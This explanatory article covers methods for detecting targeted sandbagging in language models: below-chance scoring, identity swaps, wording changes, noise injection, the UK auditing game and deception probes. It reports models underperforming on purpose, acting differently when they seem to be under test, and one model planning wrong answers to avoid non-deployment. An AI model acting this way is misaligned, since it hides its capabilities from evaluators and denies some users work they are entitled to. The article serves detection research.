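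The insecure code is most likely a side effect, although CrowdStrike acknowledges that it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* nevertheless declares, "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it. It said nothing." This treats a probable intention to censor as proof of an intention to write insecure code. DeepSeek had not officially responded when Tom's Hardware covered the research, but its silence is poor evidence of intent.

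An experiment on another Chinese model supports the side-effect explanation. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports tests by the company Hirundo on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Apps the model wrote for "a US defense contractor" were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. This is a relative figure, so if half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, about 60% of the American contractor's would be. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the risk that users could see one another's private data rose by 28%. Telling the model to write secure code didn't solve the problem.

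Hirundo then removed the model's political alignment. Luria reports that these gaps disappeared, while the model still built working apps as often as before on ten other coding tasks. If Alibaba had separately trained the model to write insecure code for Americans, removing its political alignment would probably have left that behaviour in place. The result is not conclusive, because the changes might have removed the effects of both kinds of training, and because Hirundo sells this service. Other groups have produced versions of R1 with much of the censorship removed. Running CrowdStrike's coding tasks on those versions would be an easy way to test CrowdStrike's explanation.

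### Scores below chance

Some patterns in answers favour one cause over another, most clearly a score lower than guessing would produce. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.33, so a score of 5 is about 4.6 standard deviations below chance (20/4.33). Guessing would produce a score of 5 or less about once in 8.5 million tests. Someone who scores that badly must be using information about the right answers to avoid them.

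The idea comes from tests that detect people faking an illness or injury. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual form, in which a person who claims memory loss, for example, sees two options and has to choose the correct one or guess. People with a real impairment score around 50%, while fakers may avoid the right answers and score much lower.

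For a model suspected of targeted sandbagging, the argument works best together with an identity swap. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 chemistry questions and guesses on the other 20. These are its expected scores under different assumptions about what happens when a focal user asks:

| Treatment of the focal user | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| The model answers normally | 85 |
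| It loses all access to its chemistry knowledge and guesses | 25 |
| It chooses a wrong option whenever it knows the right one | 5 |
| It does this on half of the questions it knows | 45 |
| It loses access to two thirds of what it knows and guesses instead | 45 |

The reference user's 85 right answers show that the model can do the chemistry. If the focal user gets only 25, the description may have disrupted the model. But an ordinary loss of knowledge can't explain a score of 5, so in that case the model must be avoiding right answers. A DIF flag alone can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the focal user did worse.

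The last two rows of the table show the main limit. A score of 45 could come from either deliberate avoidance or lost knowledge. To score significantly below chance, at 17 or less, this model would have to fail about 85% of the questions it knew. A model that lowered its success rate from 85% to 60% would do a lot of harm while still scoring far above that threshold.

DIF can help by identifying which type of question to test further. If a model fails only questions about toxic compounds, its overall chemistry score might stay well above chance. The investigator could write 20 new questions of the flagged type and put them to the model as a focal user. A model that was guessing would get all 20 wrong only about once in 315 attempts. The questions must be new, because any set chosen for its wrong answers will have a low score.

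An honest model can also score below chance if the wrong options seem more plausible than the right one, as in questions designed around popular misconceptions, or if the answer key is faulty. Good results for the reference user on the same questions make both explanations unlikely. However, a model might repeat a misconception only to users who seem likely to believe it. Such sycophancy could push a focal group's score below chance without any plan to harm the group.

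Clinicians consider more than the score. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats a score significantly below chance as the essential sign of faking, but says it is still unclear what poor scores well above chance mean. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* summarises a widely used set of criteria that also requires a substantial outside incentive and a check that no psychiatric, neurological or developmental condition fully explains the behaviour. An investigator of an AI model should likewise ask who would benefit from the gap in answers and whether ordinary training could explain it.

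Orthey and colleagues note that a substantial share of fakers deliberately answer at random, so a test for below-chance scores misses them. To study ways of detecting random answering, the researchers asked 73 people to fake colour blindness.

So far, models told to underperform have not shown the pattern either. In his first experiment on small models, Cacioli tested three models in four subjects, using questions with ten options. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction to underperform, although they were able to avoid right answers. When he told them to choose the option least likely to be correct, their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3%.

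The third model, Llama-3-8B, had favoured options E and F. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli repeated the test with the options in a different order. Llama still chose E about half the time, although E now contained different text. It was right on 72% of questions where E was correct and on 4% of those where A was correct.

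That 4% is below chance, even though the model was mostly choosing answers by position rather than avoiding the right one. Investigators should spread the right answers evenly over the positions before they interpret a low score. They could also check whether a model's preferred letters change with the user's identity. This would support a DIF flag but wouldn't prove sandbagging, because honest models also favour certain positions when they are unsure. Cacioli says the false-positive rate is unknown and that a more capable model might not show this pattern.

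The below-chance argument also requires questions with a fixed number of options. It doesn't apply to R1's insecure code, since there is no score that a programmer would get by guessing.

### Changing the wording or the incentive

A strategic model might treat users equally only when it appears to be under test. Evaluators can look for this with a consistency check, in which they ask the same question in formal wording that resembles an exam and in casual wording that resembles an ordinary message.

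In a 2026 experiment, three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, received 200 biosecurity questions in both formal and casual wording. When told to fail anything that looked like a test of their capabilities, the models were at most half as accurate on the formal versions as on the casual ones. Without those instructions, the wording made little difference. The experiment shows that comparing the two versions can reveal test-dependent behaviour, at least when the experimenter has asked for it, but it doesn't show how often models behave this way without being told to.

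Adding user identities to the check would give four conditions. Suppose a model gets these invented results:

| | Reference user | Focal user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal wording | 80% | 80% | none |
| Casual wording | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

With 500 independent answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 3.8 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A lack of chemistry knowledge doesn't explain the difference either, because the model answers the focal user well when the question looks like an exam. This result is better evidence of strategy than a DIF flag alone. But the formal wording might just draw the model's attention away from the user's description. The investigator could check by keeping the casual wording and telling the model that the conversation is part of an audit. If the gap disappears again, a strategy becomes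 more likely.

Another approach is to change what the model stands to gain. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) told Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems. While looking through files, the model found a note in which its developers warned that they would not deploy it if it did too well or, in the control condition, if it did badly. With the first warning, it got only 67% of 30 problems right, and one passage of its reasoning included a plan to give an incorrect answer "to stay within the safe range".

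Reversing an incentive like this helps separate strategy from an accidental weakness, which should persist whatever the note contains. Summerfield and colleagues would still want to rule out a more ordinary explanation, that a model may treat a note in its files as an instruction about how to behave. They compare such experiments to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. The model might waver between the two, but nobody would consider that a threat. They recommend control conditions, counts of how often a behaviour occurs, and caution with words such as "pretending".

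Their criticism applies to tests on user groups. One chess study they discuss counted unexpected moves as attempted hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. Similarly, an investigator who starts by assuming sabotage can interpret any wrong answer to a focal user as sabotage. The investigator needs to state an innocent explanation and what result would support it.

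### Noise injection

Tice and colleagues' main method was to add random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Noise should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever holds back the right answers before it destroys the knowledge itself, so accuracy may rise. They measured this with an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise ÷ accuracy without noise

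On science questions, Phi-3-medium had a ratio of 10.3 when told to answer wrongly and 1.03 otherwise. On questions about hazardous knowledge, the ratios for Llama-3-8B were much closer, at 1.18 and 1.07. Noise raised Mistral Large's score on the 30 mathematics problems from 67% to 100%. A classifier based on the ratio was 96% accurate on models outside its training data.

The ratio exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A model that gets 90% right can't have a ratio above 1.11, while one that gets 8% right could have a ratio as high as 12.5. Later results were also weaker. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried a version of the method on models trained to underperform without any instruction in the prompt. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but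 too inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

Noise injection would add little to an identity swap. It can show that a model is able to give better answers than it does, but the good answers to the reference user already show that. Even if noise raised accuracy for the focal user, the cause would remain unclear, because noise could disrupt an accidental association as easily as a deliberate strategy. Noise injection is more useful when a model may be underperforming for everyone, or when the investigator doesn't know which users to compare. However, it requires access to the model's weights, which companies usually keep private.

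### The UK auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran the most realistic public test of whether investigators can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two had learned to underperform on some tasks unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, and the other three were benign. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them.

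To win, the blue team had to meet three conditions:

- Give each sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% of being a sandbagger.
- Give each benign model a probability of at most 50%.
- Support each accusation with evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave all three benign models a probability of sandbagging above 90%, and judged only one model fit for deployment, which was in fact sandbagging. The rules may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but it still misidentified most of the models.

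In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought out the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, although for one of them the researchers showed this only after the game. Benign models sometimes improved too. One gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions, so the team still suspected it.

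The false accusations show how easily people and software can see purpose in ordinary mistakes. When a benign model scored 49.9% on a test, an automated analyst suggested that it might have aimed for a score close to 50%. The blue team was also suspicious when another benign model repeated commands that had already failed. They had expected that model to be more capable, but it was essentially a copy of the small model they were using as a trustworthy comparison.

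An investigator of targeted sandbagging would have one advantage over the blue team, which didn't know what triggered the underperformance. The investigator already suspects that the trigger is the user's group and can swap it. But the game tested only whether the blue team could find hidden underperformance that the red team had produced through training, so even a perfect result would not have shown that a model had chosen to underperform.

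Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A company that found a gap between user groups could train the model on correct answers for focal users without first finding the cause. It should keep a copy of the original model, because the training might destroy evidence that an investigator would need.

### Asking the model and looking inside it

Asking a model about its purpose is simple but unreliable, because models sometimes confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three, including one about whether it had been trained to underperform on certain evaluations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six, and three other models, from Google and OpenAI, on none. An investigator should therefore put the same questions to models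 known to be honest, and give little weight to any confession those models also make.

A probe is a simple statistical test for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, so it does not rely on the model's written output. It is based on examples in which the model was told to be honest or dishonest. In the auditing game, probe scores were clearly higher for one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, even after the researchers controlled for whether its answers were correct. This suggests that the probe was detecting more than mistakes. However, the probes failed to detect the other sandbagging model and were triggered by harmless behaviour in a benign one.

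*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can effectively detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words. For its questions about Chinese political censorship, an AI judge labelled answers as truthful or deceptive after seeing only the question and the final answer. A probe that matches those labels has picked out misleading answers, but the labels don't show whether the model was trying to mislead anyone.

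Probes could add more to a DIF flag than methods based on answers alone. The investigator would run the same questions under both identities and compare the probe's scores, so that each model served as its own control for harmless habits. If the scores were higher only when the model gave focal users wrong answers, that would suggest the model was representing those answers as false rather than simply getting the chemistry wrong. The investigator would still need the training data or the developer's internal records to find out whether the developer had trained the model to give those users wrong answers.
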